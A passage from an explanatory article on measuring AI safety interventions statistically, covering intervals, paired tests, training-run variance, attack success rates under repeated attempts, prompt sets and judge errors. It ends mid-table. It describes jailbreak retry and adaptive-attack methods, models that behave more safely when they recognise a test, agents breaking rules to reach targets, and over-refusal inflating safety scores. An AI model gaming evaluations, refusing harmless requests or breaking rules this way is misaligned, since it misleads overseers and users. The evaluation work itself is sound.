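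Theory gives some support for a constant odds ratio in preference tuning. In the formula for the ideal tuned model, a fixed gap in score changes the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor, whatever the odds were before. But this holds for individual prompts, not for a whole test set. Suppose half the prompts in a test get a harmful response 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and tuning cuts the odds on every prompt to a quarter of their original value. The two rates fall to 69.2% and 2.7%, so the overall rate falls from 50% to 36%. The odds ratio for the whole test is 0.56, although it is 0.25 for every prompt. Two teams could therefore get different odds ratios from the same intervention just because one test set has a wider spread of difficulty.

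### Baselines and the floor

An intervention can't lower a 4% harmful-output rate by more than 4 percentage points, however good it is. This limit is called a floor effect, and it makes whatever a developer adds last look weaker. Suppose a model starts at 40%, and a developer adds three interventions in turn, each of which halves the remaining rate. They remove 20, 10 and 5 points, so the last looks a quarter as strong as the first only because of the order in which they were added.

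Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, ran into a version of this. In systems with an output classifier, they trained the model to avoid responses close to the classifier's cut-off, where the classifier is least reliable, and had another language model score the harmfulness of what came through. In one experiment they tried three classifiers with the same 7-billion-parameter model. With the largest classifier, the mean harm score fell from 0.19 to 0.03. With two much smaller ones, it fell from 0.46 to 0.11 and from 0.50 to 0.14. (These are mean scores and not harmful-output rates, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

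Ball and Haupt write that the smaller classifiers reduced harmfulness more strongly, which is true in absolute terms because their drops were about twice as large. In relative terms, the largest classifier's system improved most, losing well over 80% of its harm score while the others lost about three quarters. The smaller, weaker classifiers had let more harm through before training, so training had more to remove.

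Relative reductions can also mislead when rates are near zero, because they rest on very few cases. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested models on 40 simulated workplace tasks, each worded two ways, in which a model could reach its target by breaking a rule. The share of runs with a serious violation fell from 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 55.6% for Gemini 3.0 Pro to 43.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's rate fell by nine times as many percentage points, but its relative reduction was only 21%, compared with 100% for Claude. Claude's reduction came from a single run out of about 80. Li and colleagues' intervals for the percentage-point change include zero for both pairs, so neither improvement is well established.

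### Zero harmful outputs

The textbook 95% interval for a rate is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where p̂ is the observed rate and n the number of prompts. If p̂ is 0, the interval has no width at all, as if the team were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred items (CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies it for large samples). In their simulations, where they knew the true rate, the supposed 95% intervals from 100 items contained it 92.5% of the time.

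If the true harmful-output rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts all get safe responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 prompts and a true rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Getting 300 safe responses is therefore evidence against a true rate much above 1%, but not strong evidence against one slightly below it. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A team that wants to claim a rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 prompts without one harmful response.

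Li and colleagues apply a slightly stricter version to Claude Opus 4.7, which had no serious violations. They use 2.5% instead of 5%, and they count the 40 tasks rather than the 80 runs because two wordings of one task are too alike to count separately. Their upper bound is 8.81%. Most readers of a table that lists 0.0% would not guess that the true violation rate could be one task in twelve.

For small counts above zero, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

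$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With 3 harmful responses in 300, the textbook interval runs from −0.1% to 2.1% and the Wilson interval from 0.3% to 2.9%. If intervention B's 1% rate came from a test of that size, the true rate could be nearly three times as high.

### When both systems answer the same prompts

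Most teams run the same prompts through the baseline and the changed system. Each prompt then gives a pair of results, and the pairs contain information that the two overall rates don't. Here is an example with 500 prompts:

| | Safe with the intervention | Harmful with the intervention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful at baseline** | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| **Safe at baseline** | 285 | 15 | 300 |
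| **Total** | 325 | 175 | 500 |

The harmful-output rate fell from 40% to 35%. If an analyst treats these as two separate samples of 500, the 95% interval for the reduction is −1 to 11 percentage points, so the intervention may have had no effect.

McNemar's test uses only the 55 prompts whose result changed. If the intervention made no difference, a change in either direction would be equally likely, and the 55 should split about evenly. They split 40 to 15. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

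$$\chi^2 = \frac{(40-15)^2}{40+15} = \frac{625}{55} \approx 11.4$$

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in a thousand tests. The other 445 prompts give no information about the direction of the effect, because both systems did the same thing on them.

The pairs also give a narrower interval. Score each prompt 1 if it changed to safe, −1 if it changed to harmful and 0 otherwise, and call this score d. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error of the average score as

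$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\sum_i (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n-1}}$$

The standard error of the paired difference is 1.5 points here, so the interval for the reduction is about 2 to 8 points. Pairing narrows the interval because some requests are hard for both systems to handle safely, and subtracting one system's result from the other's on each request cancels that shared difficulty.

Li and colleagues' separate intervals for Grok 4.20 (49% to 76%) and Qwen3.6-27B (30% to 58%) overlap, which many readers would take to mean that the two models might be equally safe. But the paired difference is 19 percentage points, with an interval of 5 to 33, which excludes zero.

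Paired counts can also weaken a claim. Li and colleagues compared a small and a large version of OpenAI's gpt-oss over 80 runs. They describe a substantial regression because the large version did worse on 10 runs, but it also did better on 4. If each of those 14 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. The matching comparison for Qwen3.6 split 13 to 1 in favour of the larger model, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

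### Similar prompts

McNemar's test and the intervals so far assume that the prompts are independent. Test sets often break this assumption by including the same request in several wordings. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the next, so five wordings of one request tell a team less than five different requests. Analysts call such a group of prompts a cluster. The clustered standard error adds a term to the ordinary one:

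$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}(d_{i,c}-\bar d)(d_{j,c}-\bar d)}$$

For each cluster c, the triple sum adds the products of the deviations for every pair of prompts in the cluster. If prompts in a cluster tend to change together, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Suppose the 500 prompts were 100 requests in five wordings each, and the changes within a request had a correlation of 0.5. The variance would be 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large, and the interval of 2 to 8 points would widen to about 0 to 10.

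Asking a model the same prompt many times also creates clusters. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, cites work by Miller in which standard errors that accounted for clustering were more than three times the naive ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) attributes to Messing the finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

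A simple remedy is to resample whole clusters. Li and colleagues drew 40 tasks at random from their 40, with repeats allowed, kept both runs of each task together, and recalculated the rates. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Resampling works less well with few clusters. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small tests with clustered questions, even the clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters got the coverage right.

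*Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) explains that in medical trials, ignoring clusters makes intervals too narrow, while ignoring matching usually makes them too wide. An analyst who makes both mistakes may get intervals of a reasonable width by accident.

### Training the model again

All these intervals describe particular trained models. If the team repeated the training with the same data and settings, it would get a somewhat different model, because the order of the training examples and other details depend on a random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data, five times for each combination of model and dataset, and tested each resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the share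 of requests that the model fulfilled was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken safeguards, so the spread may not be the same for a safety intervention. But *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* (2026), which does test a safety intervention, reports an eight-point difference in harm score between two runs of the same set-up. That test was tiny, and part of the gap is probably due to chance in the sampled responses.

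In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) pretrained three models on each of 25 data recipes, then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in different orders. Across the resulting 150 models, each with a billion parameters, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed under attack, the pretraining run for 32% and the order of the safety training examples for 19%. On these estimates, about half of the variance came from the pretraining run and the example order, which no developer chose. The intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the data recipe), and larger models may behave differently.

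This matters most for data filtering, because random variation in training can affect both the filtered model and the otherwise identical unfiltered model. With preference tuning, only the tuning run adds random variation. A system prompt adds none, although its effect may still differ between models.

More prompts can't solve this. If the effect varies between training runs with standard deviation τ, and the standard error from the prompts is s, the variance of an average over R runs is roughly

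$$\frac{\tau^2}{R} + s^2$$

Fraser and colleagues' worst case suggests a τ of about 4 points. In the 500-prompt example, where s was 1.5 points and the reduction was 5, that τ gives an interval of 5 ± 8.4 points for the method's effect with one training run. Using 10,000 prompts narrows the interval only to ± 7.9, while evaluating five training runs on the original 500 prompts narrows it to ± 4.5. Extra runs would help less if τ were smaller, but a team with one trained model cannot estimate τ.

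Many teams don't repeat the training because it is expensive. *SHARD* (2026), which presents a training method, reports sampling responses five times from one trained version of each model because retraining every model would have cost too much. The results varied little between samples, but the paper acknowledges that resampling is no substitute for retraining. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh the value of single runs of five models against that of five runs of one model.

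Whether a team needs the extra training runs depends on what it wants to estimate. A company deciding whether to release a particular model wants the harmful-output rate of those exact weights, so one run is enough. A paper that recommends a training method to other developers makes a claim about models that don't exist yet. That claim requires runs with different seeds, because each seed is another version of the treatment.

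### What to report

A team should publish both raw rates and the counts behind them, with an interval for each rate and for the reduction. If both systems answered the same prompts, it should also publish the four counts in the paired table. A reader can work out the three effect measures and run McNemar's test from the counts 160, 40, 15 and 285. If the team reports the same result only as "a 12.5% reduction in harmful outputs", readers can't work out either rate, and a casual reader may well take the figure to mean 12.5 percentage points.

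The report should also give the number of distinct requests behind the prompts and the number of training runs behind each model. None of the intervals account for the judge's mistakes, which need a separate check. For very small tests, counts are more informative than percentages. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals* compares one method that kept 50% of refusals after an attack with another that kept 20%. The test had ten prompts, so these percentages represent five responses and two, and the paper reports that the difference isn't statistically significant.

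## How much depends on the test prompts and the number of attempts?

Counts and intervals show how precisely a team measured an attack success rate (ASR), but two teams can report precise ASRs that measure different things. The quantity that an ASR estimates depends on the success criteria, the goals that the test prompts represent, and the test conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues include the attacker's knowledge and number of attempts in those conditions.

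Two ASRs support a claim about which system is safer if they have both conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and validity means that each ASR measures its own quantity well. The medical trial with unequal follow-up periods lacks coherence. With equal periods it would be coherent, but it would still lack validity if the researchers recorded every patient who moved away as alive.

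Studies usually compute "attack success rate" as the share of harmful requests on which an attacker succeeds, but they differ in how many attempts they allow per request. The name adds to the confusion because it suggests the share of individual attempts that succeed.

### One response against 392

Chouldechova and colleagues re-examine a study by Huang and others that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a small open model from Meta. The study reported success rates of 0.89 for a new attack and 0.31 for an older one. For the new attack, Huang and others sampled eight responses under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge labelled it. For the older attack, they generated one response per request.

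If each attempt at a request has probability p of producing a harmful response, and the attempts are independent, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

An attack that works 1% of the time (p) and gets 392 attempts (K) has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, which is higher than both published figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also have given the older attack 392 attempts, using the intermediate prompts it produced before its final one.

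They then ran their own test on the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with 100 requests and 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. The rate of harmful output for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one harmful response in 49 rose with temperature. A higher temperature made a harmful response less likely for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to a small one, which is often enough to produce a harmful response in 49 attempts.

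In a third test, Chouldechova and colleagues used no attack. Chu and others had compared 17 attacks, with about 50 attempts per request, against a baseline of sending each plain request once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded for 31% of requests, the best attack for 88%, and most of the other attacks for less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent this model the same 160 requests, unaltered, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests got at least one harmful response. The judges weren't identical, so the small gap between 83% and 88% means little, but retrying alone seems to do about as well as a sophisticated attack. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and these rates don't show how current models behave, but repeated attempts can raise the chance of getting a harmful response from any model whose responses vary.

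### An intervention looks weaker after more attempts

The case studies compare attacks, but the same formula applies to a model before and after an intervention. Suppose an intervention cuts p from 10% to 1% on every request.

| Attempts per request | ASR at baseline | ASR with the intervention | Percentage-point reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 | 90% | 0.09 |
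| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 55.6 | 85% | 0.06 |
| 100 | 99.997% | 63.4% | 36.6 | 37% | 0.00005 |
| 392 | 100% | 98.1% | 1.9 | 2% | practically 0 |

Every row describes the same two models. With more attempts, the relative reduction shrinks, the percentage-point reduction grows and then shrinks, and the odds ratio makes the intervention look increasingly strong. A developer who reports a 90% reduction and a critic who reports a 2% reduction could therefore both be right about these models.

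One way to describe this intervention without choosing K is to count the attempts an attacker needs. For an even chance of success, an attacker needs about 7 attempts at baseline and 69 with the intervention. The ratio is about 10.5 whatever chance of success the attacker wants, because it equals log(1 − 0.10) / log(1 − 0.01). Medical researchers use a similar figure, the hazard ratio, to compare survival in a way that doesn't depend on the length of the trial. A single ratio works only if it is constant, which here requires every request to have the same p.

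The right number of attempts, K, depends on the harm. The rate of harmful outputs at one attempt is the relevant measure for the total amount of abuse a chatbot writes to a million ordinary users, most of whom ask once. A large K is more relevant for instructions that would be dangerous in the hands of a single person, because that person needs only one success and may try hundreds of times.

### When some requests are harder than others

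The value of p varies across real requests. Suppose it again starts at 10% for every request. Intervention A lowers it to 1% for all of them. Intervention B lowers it to zero for nine requests in ten and leaves the tenth unchanged. Both reduce the rate at one attempt from 10% to 1%, so a test with one response per request can't distinguish them. After 100 attempts, the rate is 63% with A and 10% with B.

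Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over the values from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. If the values of p follow such a curve, the success rate after a large number N of attempts is approximately

$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

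where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α is small when many requests have a p close to zero. Ten times as many attempts multiply the share of requests that still hold out by 10^(−α). One of the paper's simulations sets α to 0.4 and β to 4, which gives an average p of about 9%. After 100 attempts, nearly three quarters of such requests would have succeeded. If every request had a p of exactly 9%, practically all of them would have.

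The team fitted the curve to 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate after 1,000. The predictions missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract, or 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a naive method. This could save testers a lot of sampling. But the fitted values apply only to one set of prompts, one attack, one model and one judge, so testers must refit them after an intervention. The curve also assumes that every request eventually succeeds, so for intervention B it would predict a slow climb towards 100%, when the true rate stops at 10%.

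Differences in spread can reverse a ranking as the number of attempts grows. Feng, Liu and colleagues found that one attack on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini did worse than another with a single attempt but better with 15. Two interventions could swap ranks in the same way, as A and B do once A loses its tie.

### Prompts that aren't harmful

Chu and others evaluated models with 160 requests from 16 categories of content that AI companies' usage policies restrict. Even without an attack, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories up to 94% did. When Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests, they found that many were innocuous. One asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Several began with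 "Can you", so a model could count as unsafe for replying that it could help.

Harmless prompts in a test of harmful outputs can make over-refusal look like safety. Suppose 30 of 100 test prompts are harmless. The baseline model answers all 30, along with 20 of the 70 harmful ones, and the judge counts every answer as a success for the attacker. An intervention that makes the model refuse the 30 harmless prompts and changes nothing else would cut the attack success rate from 50% to 20% without preventing any harm.

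Comparisons between categories of harm have a related problem because nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice's test on adult content and a graduate-level test on hate speech. If an intervention seems to help more with one kind of harm than another, the prompts for the second kind may have been harder.

### Another set of prompts, another ranking

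Different sets of harmful prompts can give different results. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran the same eight fixed templates over two standard collections, the 200 requests of HarmBench and the 100 of JailbreakBench, with the same judge and the temperature at 0. The attack success rate against Llama 3.1 8B was 56.5% on HarmBench and 56% on JailbreakBench. Against GPT-4o it was 34% and 65%. GPT-4o therefore looks clearly safer than Llama on HarmBench and slightly less safe on JailbreakBench, although with 100 requests the second difference could be chance.

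*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison. It updates AIR-BENCH 2024, a set of prompts organised around risks named in laws and company policies. Language models rewrote the old prompts to be more realistic and added 21 new risks. The team then tested 14 models in English on both versions, using the same judge, which gave 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for an evasive or partial response and 0 for full compliance.

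The new prompts lowered the average score by only 0.06, but the change varied widely between models. Kimi K2 fell from 0.81 to 0.62 and DeepSeek V3.2 from 0.69 to 0.49, while Llama 3.3 70B rose from 0.61 to 0.64. Kimi K2 was therefore 0.20 ahead of Llama 3.3 70B on the 2024 prompts but 0.02 behind it on the new ones. If these two sets of scores had come from one model before and after an intervention, the intervention would have appeared to produce a large gain on the 2024 prompts but none on the new ones.

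Naphade and colleagues conclude that the largest drops were among the more compliant models, but Kimi K2 doesn't fit that pattern, since it was the fourth safest of the 14 on the old prompts. The paper gives no intervals, so differences of a few hundredths may be noise. The drop is also hard to attribute to fresh wording alone, because half of the new prompts carry a preamble meant to weaken the model's safeguards. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both versions. On the new version, this was because moderation in each company's interface blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Those scores describe the whole system and don't show what preference tuning did for either model.

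Old test sets can also become too easy to show any difference. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) cite average scores of at least 99% in one existing suite of safety tests and 97.5% in another. An average of 99% leaves at most one percentage point to gain. The researchers had a language model write new harmful prompts based on documented AI incidents, and kept those that were difficult and on which the models in a panel scored differently. On the old tests, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 scored 93.3% and the 27-billion version 92.2%. On the new prompts they scored 93.8% and 85.5%, which widened the gap from about one point to about eight.

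The old and new rankings of the tested models were almost unrelated, with a Kendall correlation of −0.016 (1 means identical orders and −1 means opposite ones). Much of the mismatch arose because the old suite's average combined seven tests of refusal with two that checked responses for harmful language. Using only the seven refusal tests raised the correlation to 0.67. The new failure rates shouldn't be read as typical, because Deniz and colleagues chose prompts on which models tend to fail and to differ from one another.

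### Prompts like the ones used in training

A fixed prompt set can favour one intervention over another. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found an unusual number of openly alarming phrases, such as "commit identity theft", in HarmBench and another common collection, AdvBench. Even unskilled criminals would rarely use such phrases. A model tuned to refuse requests worded this way may learn to react to the phrases more than to the purpose behind them.

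Suppose 90% of a test's prompts use alarming wording, but only 20% of harmful requests in real use do. Without an intervention, the model responds harmfully to 40% of each kind. Tuning on similar prompts lowers this to 4% for alarming wording and 30% for plain wording. An output classifier, which checks only the response, lowers both to 15%.

| | Rate on the test | Rate in real use |
|---|---|---|
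| No intervention | 40% | 40% |
| Tuning on similar prompts | 6.6% | 24.8% |
| Output classifier | 15% | 15% |

Tuning ranks first on the test, but the classifier ranks first in real use. Both figures for tuning are correct averages over different mixes of prompts. A tester who doesn't know the real mix can at least report separate rates for the two kinds of wording.

In the extreme case, the test prompts are in the training data. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that running the same benchmark on two versions of a system is then no longer a valid comparison, because the newer version may have learned the items. Prompts written after training ends avoid this problem, but they can still resemble the training prompts in style, particularly if the same language model wrote both.

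### Models that recognise a test

Some models write in their reasoning that a prompt looks like a test. If they behave more safely when they classify a prompt this way, a test underestimates the harm they would do in use. Subtracting one harmful-output rate from another may not remove this bias, because an intervention can change how often the model classifies prompts as tests.

Suppose a model gives harmful responses to 40% of requests when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested and to 20% when it does. If further training raises recognition from 10% to 50% of test prompts and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls from 38% to 30%. The rate in real use stays at 40%, because there is no test to recognise.

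Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, measured how often open reasoning models mention being tested. In their main experiments, models did so in 12.6% to 51.8% of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. In the OLMo 3 family, the share was similar after supervised fine-tuning and after direct preference optimisation, but substantially higher after a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Comparing OLMo 3 before and after that last stage would therefore mix any real change in safety with a change in how often the model mentions tests.

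The effect of this recognition on refusals is much less clear. The team found 5,000 neurons in the model QwQ-32B that behave differently when the model mentions a test, and held each at its average value from other passages. The model then almost stopped mentioning tests and refused less. But refusals fell even in runs that had never mentioned a test, and the text about testing accounted for only 4% to 10% of the fall. When the researchers preserved the part of the neurons' output that points in a direction associated with refusal, about half of the lost refusals came back, while mentions of tests stayed rare. The same neurons seem to contribute to both behaviours, so a drop in refusals after holding them fixed doesn't show that the model had been refusing because it recognised the test. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and the team measured this with a probe that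 may not capture it correctly.

### Equal budgets

He and colleagues propose comparing attacks under an equal budget of calls, where a call is one response from the model under test. Refusals, blocked responses and responses used to prepare an attack all count. They stop testing a request at the first success or when the budget runs out. They chose calls as the unit because every attack needs them and anyone can count them, whereas outsiders can only guess how much computation a commercial model uses. Providers also limit calls and may suspend accounts that send too many suspicious prompts.

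The ranking of 11 attacks depended on how many calls each was allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, one attack had a success rate of 60.5% after 5 calls, compared with 43.5% for another. After 100 calls, the first had reached 91.5% and the second 96%. He et al. therefore recommend publishing the full curve of success rate against number of calls. To evaluate an intervention, a team would plot one curve for the baseline and one for the changed system, and readers could compare them at the number of attempts relevant to their concern.

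Attacks with the same number of calls can take different amounts of effort, because the budget doesn't count the length of the prompts, their price or the time people spend writing templates. It also doesn't yet cover conversations of several turns. Many of the attacks use a second language model to write prompts, and He and colleagues count its calls separately. In one attack, replacing this second model with another of similar size raised average success on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49%, with the budget unchanged.

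### Reporting every configuration

Most attacks have settings of their own, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional figures. Variant sensitivity measures how far the best configuration is above the average one:

$$\text{VSM} = \frac{\text{best ASR} - \text{mean ASR}}{\text{best ASR}}$$

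Union coverage is the share of prompts on which at least one configuration succeeds. They tested 36 configurations of one attack on three small models, with 100 prompts from HarmBench. The last column below shows what union coverage would be if all prompts were equally vulnerable and each configuration were one independent attempt. It is calculated from the mean rate with the formula for repeated attempts, and isn't in their paper.

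| Model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | Variant sensitivity | Union coverage | 36 attempts at the mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% | 63% |

These figures would help readers identify a safeguard that works against only one configuration. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration succeeded on 81% of prompts and the second-best on 80%. A safeguard that blocked only the best one would reduce the ASR to 0% in a test limited to that configuration, but an attacker could change one setting and succeed almost as often as before.

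Maple and colleagues also take the gap between the best configuration and the union as a sign that different configurations work on different prompts. That may be true, but 36 configurations are also 36 attempts, and the last column shows that retries alone could produce unions this large. The column probably overstates what retries would achieve, because real prompts differ in difficulty. Running the best configuration 36 times would show whether retries explain the gap, but the paper has no such control. Variant sensitivity and union coverage also depend on which configurations the tester includes. Adding 36 useless ones would raise Mistral's variant sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.90, and adding configurations can never lower union coverage.

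### Attacks adapted to one defence

Both proposals rely on attacks designed before anyone had seen the safeguard under test. A safeguard can do well against such an attack by disrupting the particular way it works. One of the automated attacks that He and colleagues tested learns from the target's responses. It succeeded on 92% of HarmBench requests against Llama 3.1 8B but only 16% against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They suggest that gpt-oss refuses in such uniform language that the attack had little to learn from. A different attack, also limited to 100 calls, succeeded on 97% of requests against gpt-oss-120b.

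An attacker who studies a particular safeguard can look for whatever works against it, so the best result from ready-made attacks is only a lower bound on what an adapted attack could achieve. If one safeguard holds the ASR to 5% and another to 20% in the same test, the order could still reverse once someone attacks each with methods designed for it. To compare the two against adapted attacks, a team would need to put the same effort into attacking both. The team can match the number of calls to each model, but a week of an expert's time is harder to equate because the results depend on the expert and on luck.

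## How much depends on who judges the output?

Two teams can send the same prompts the same number of times and still report different rates if they use different judges to decide which responses are harmful. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and scored the responses with three judges. The average attack success rate was 68.3% when judged with a list of refusal phrases, 20.0% with a fine-tuned classifier and 26.8% with a language model given a written rubric. For an attack that translated the requests into languages with little training data, the rate was 96.0% with the phrase list and 2.7% with the language model.

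### Three outcomes that studies call harmful

The word list counts a response as a success for the attacker if it contains none of the listed phrases, so it measures the absence of a refusal. When Nguyen and colleagues read 50 responses that one model gave to the translation attack, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. None of these would help a criminal, but the word list counts them all as successes because they contain no refusal phrase.

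Other studies count responses that break a content policy. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, built a Chinese test that labels each response as safe, unsafe or disputed under such a policy. A clean refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe. If a user pastes in a passage that breaks the policy and asks for a translation, a faithful translation counts as unsafe because it repeats the harmful meaning, even though it gives little new help to a user who already had the passage.

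For weapons or fraud, the important outcome is whether a response would help someone do harm. StrongREJECT, a scoring method that Souly and others published in 2024, comes closer to this. A judge model decides whether the response is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0), then rates from 1 to 5 how specific it is (s) and how convincing (c). The score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

A refusal always scores 0. A compliant answer scores 0.25 if it is vague and rated 2 for both qualities, and 0.75 if it is rated 4 for both. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so the two ratings had to add up to at least 7.

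A judge without expert knowledge may give high marks to instructions that sound convincing but wouldn't work. This matters most for data filtering, because models trained on filtered data can give fluent but wrong answers.

An intervention can make a model refuse less often while giving users less actual help. Training a model to give safe partial answers, for example, may have both effects.

The rates below are averages over the three models that Nguyen and colleagues tested.

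| Test condition | No refusal phrase | Classifier | Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional frame | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks by the word list and the classifier, but last by the rubric. The classifier isn't simply more lenient than the rubric, since it counted no successes for the fictional frame, where the rubric counted some. The study has no human labels for individual responses, so it can't show which judge was right about the fictional frame. Its rubric judge also used a different language model from the original StrongREJECT, so earlier accuracy checks don't apply to this judge.

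### What a judge's errors do to a reduction

Even with a clear definition of harm, a judge makes two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it labels harmful, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. If α is the true harmful-output rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

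$$\text{measured rate} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

If a judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones, and an intervention cuts the true rate of harmful outputs from 20% to 2%, the measured rate falls from 22% (0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80%) to 6.7% (0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98%). The true relative reduction is 90%, but the measured reduction is only about 70%, because false alarms account for 4.9 of the remaining 6.7 percentage points.

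The percentage-point reduction suffers less. Subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)$$

which is 0.85 × 18 = 15.3 points here. Missed harm shrinks this figure but does nothing to the relative reduction: if the FPR were 0, both measured rates would be 90% of the true ones and their ratio would be correct. False alarms damage the relative reduction because they set a floor. An intervention that removed every harmful response would still measure 5% with this judge, and its relative reduction could never exceed 77%. The better the intervention, the more of its remaining measured harm consists of the judge's mistakes.

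False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. With an FPR of 5% and independent errors, a request that gets ten harmless responses has a 40% chance of being counted as a success. Nguyen and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer 50 unaltered requests 100 times each. The word list found at least one success for 100% of the requests, the classifier for 80% and the rubric for 50%. An informal reading by hand found at least one for about 42%.

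### Interventions that change the style of answers

So far the judge has had the same error rates before and after the intervention, but they can differ. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it measures the first at 46% and the second at 60%. Its TPR is 76% and its FPR 16% on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Equal accuracy isn't enough to make the systems comparable, because the judge's mistakes can lower one system's measured ASR and raise the other's.

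In practice, a judge's error rate can depend on which model it is judging. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this error with other models. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) cites work in which small changes in the style of responses raised a judge's rate of missed harm by up to 24 points. Interventions often change style. A tuned model may apologise more, add warnings or write longer answers.

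Here are three interventions that start from the baseline above, with a true rate of 20% and a measured rate of 22%.

| What the intervention does | True rate afterwards | TPR | FPR | Measured rate | Measured relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts harm, same style | 2% | 0.9 | 0.05 | 6.7% | 70% |
| Changes only the style, so that the judge misses more harm | 20% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 14% | 36% |
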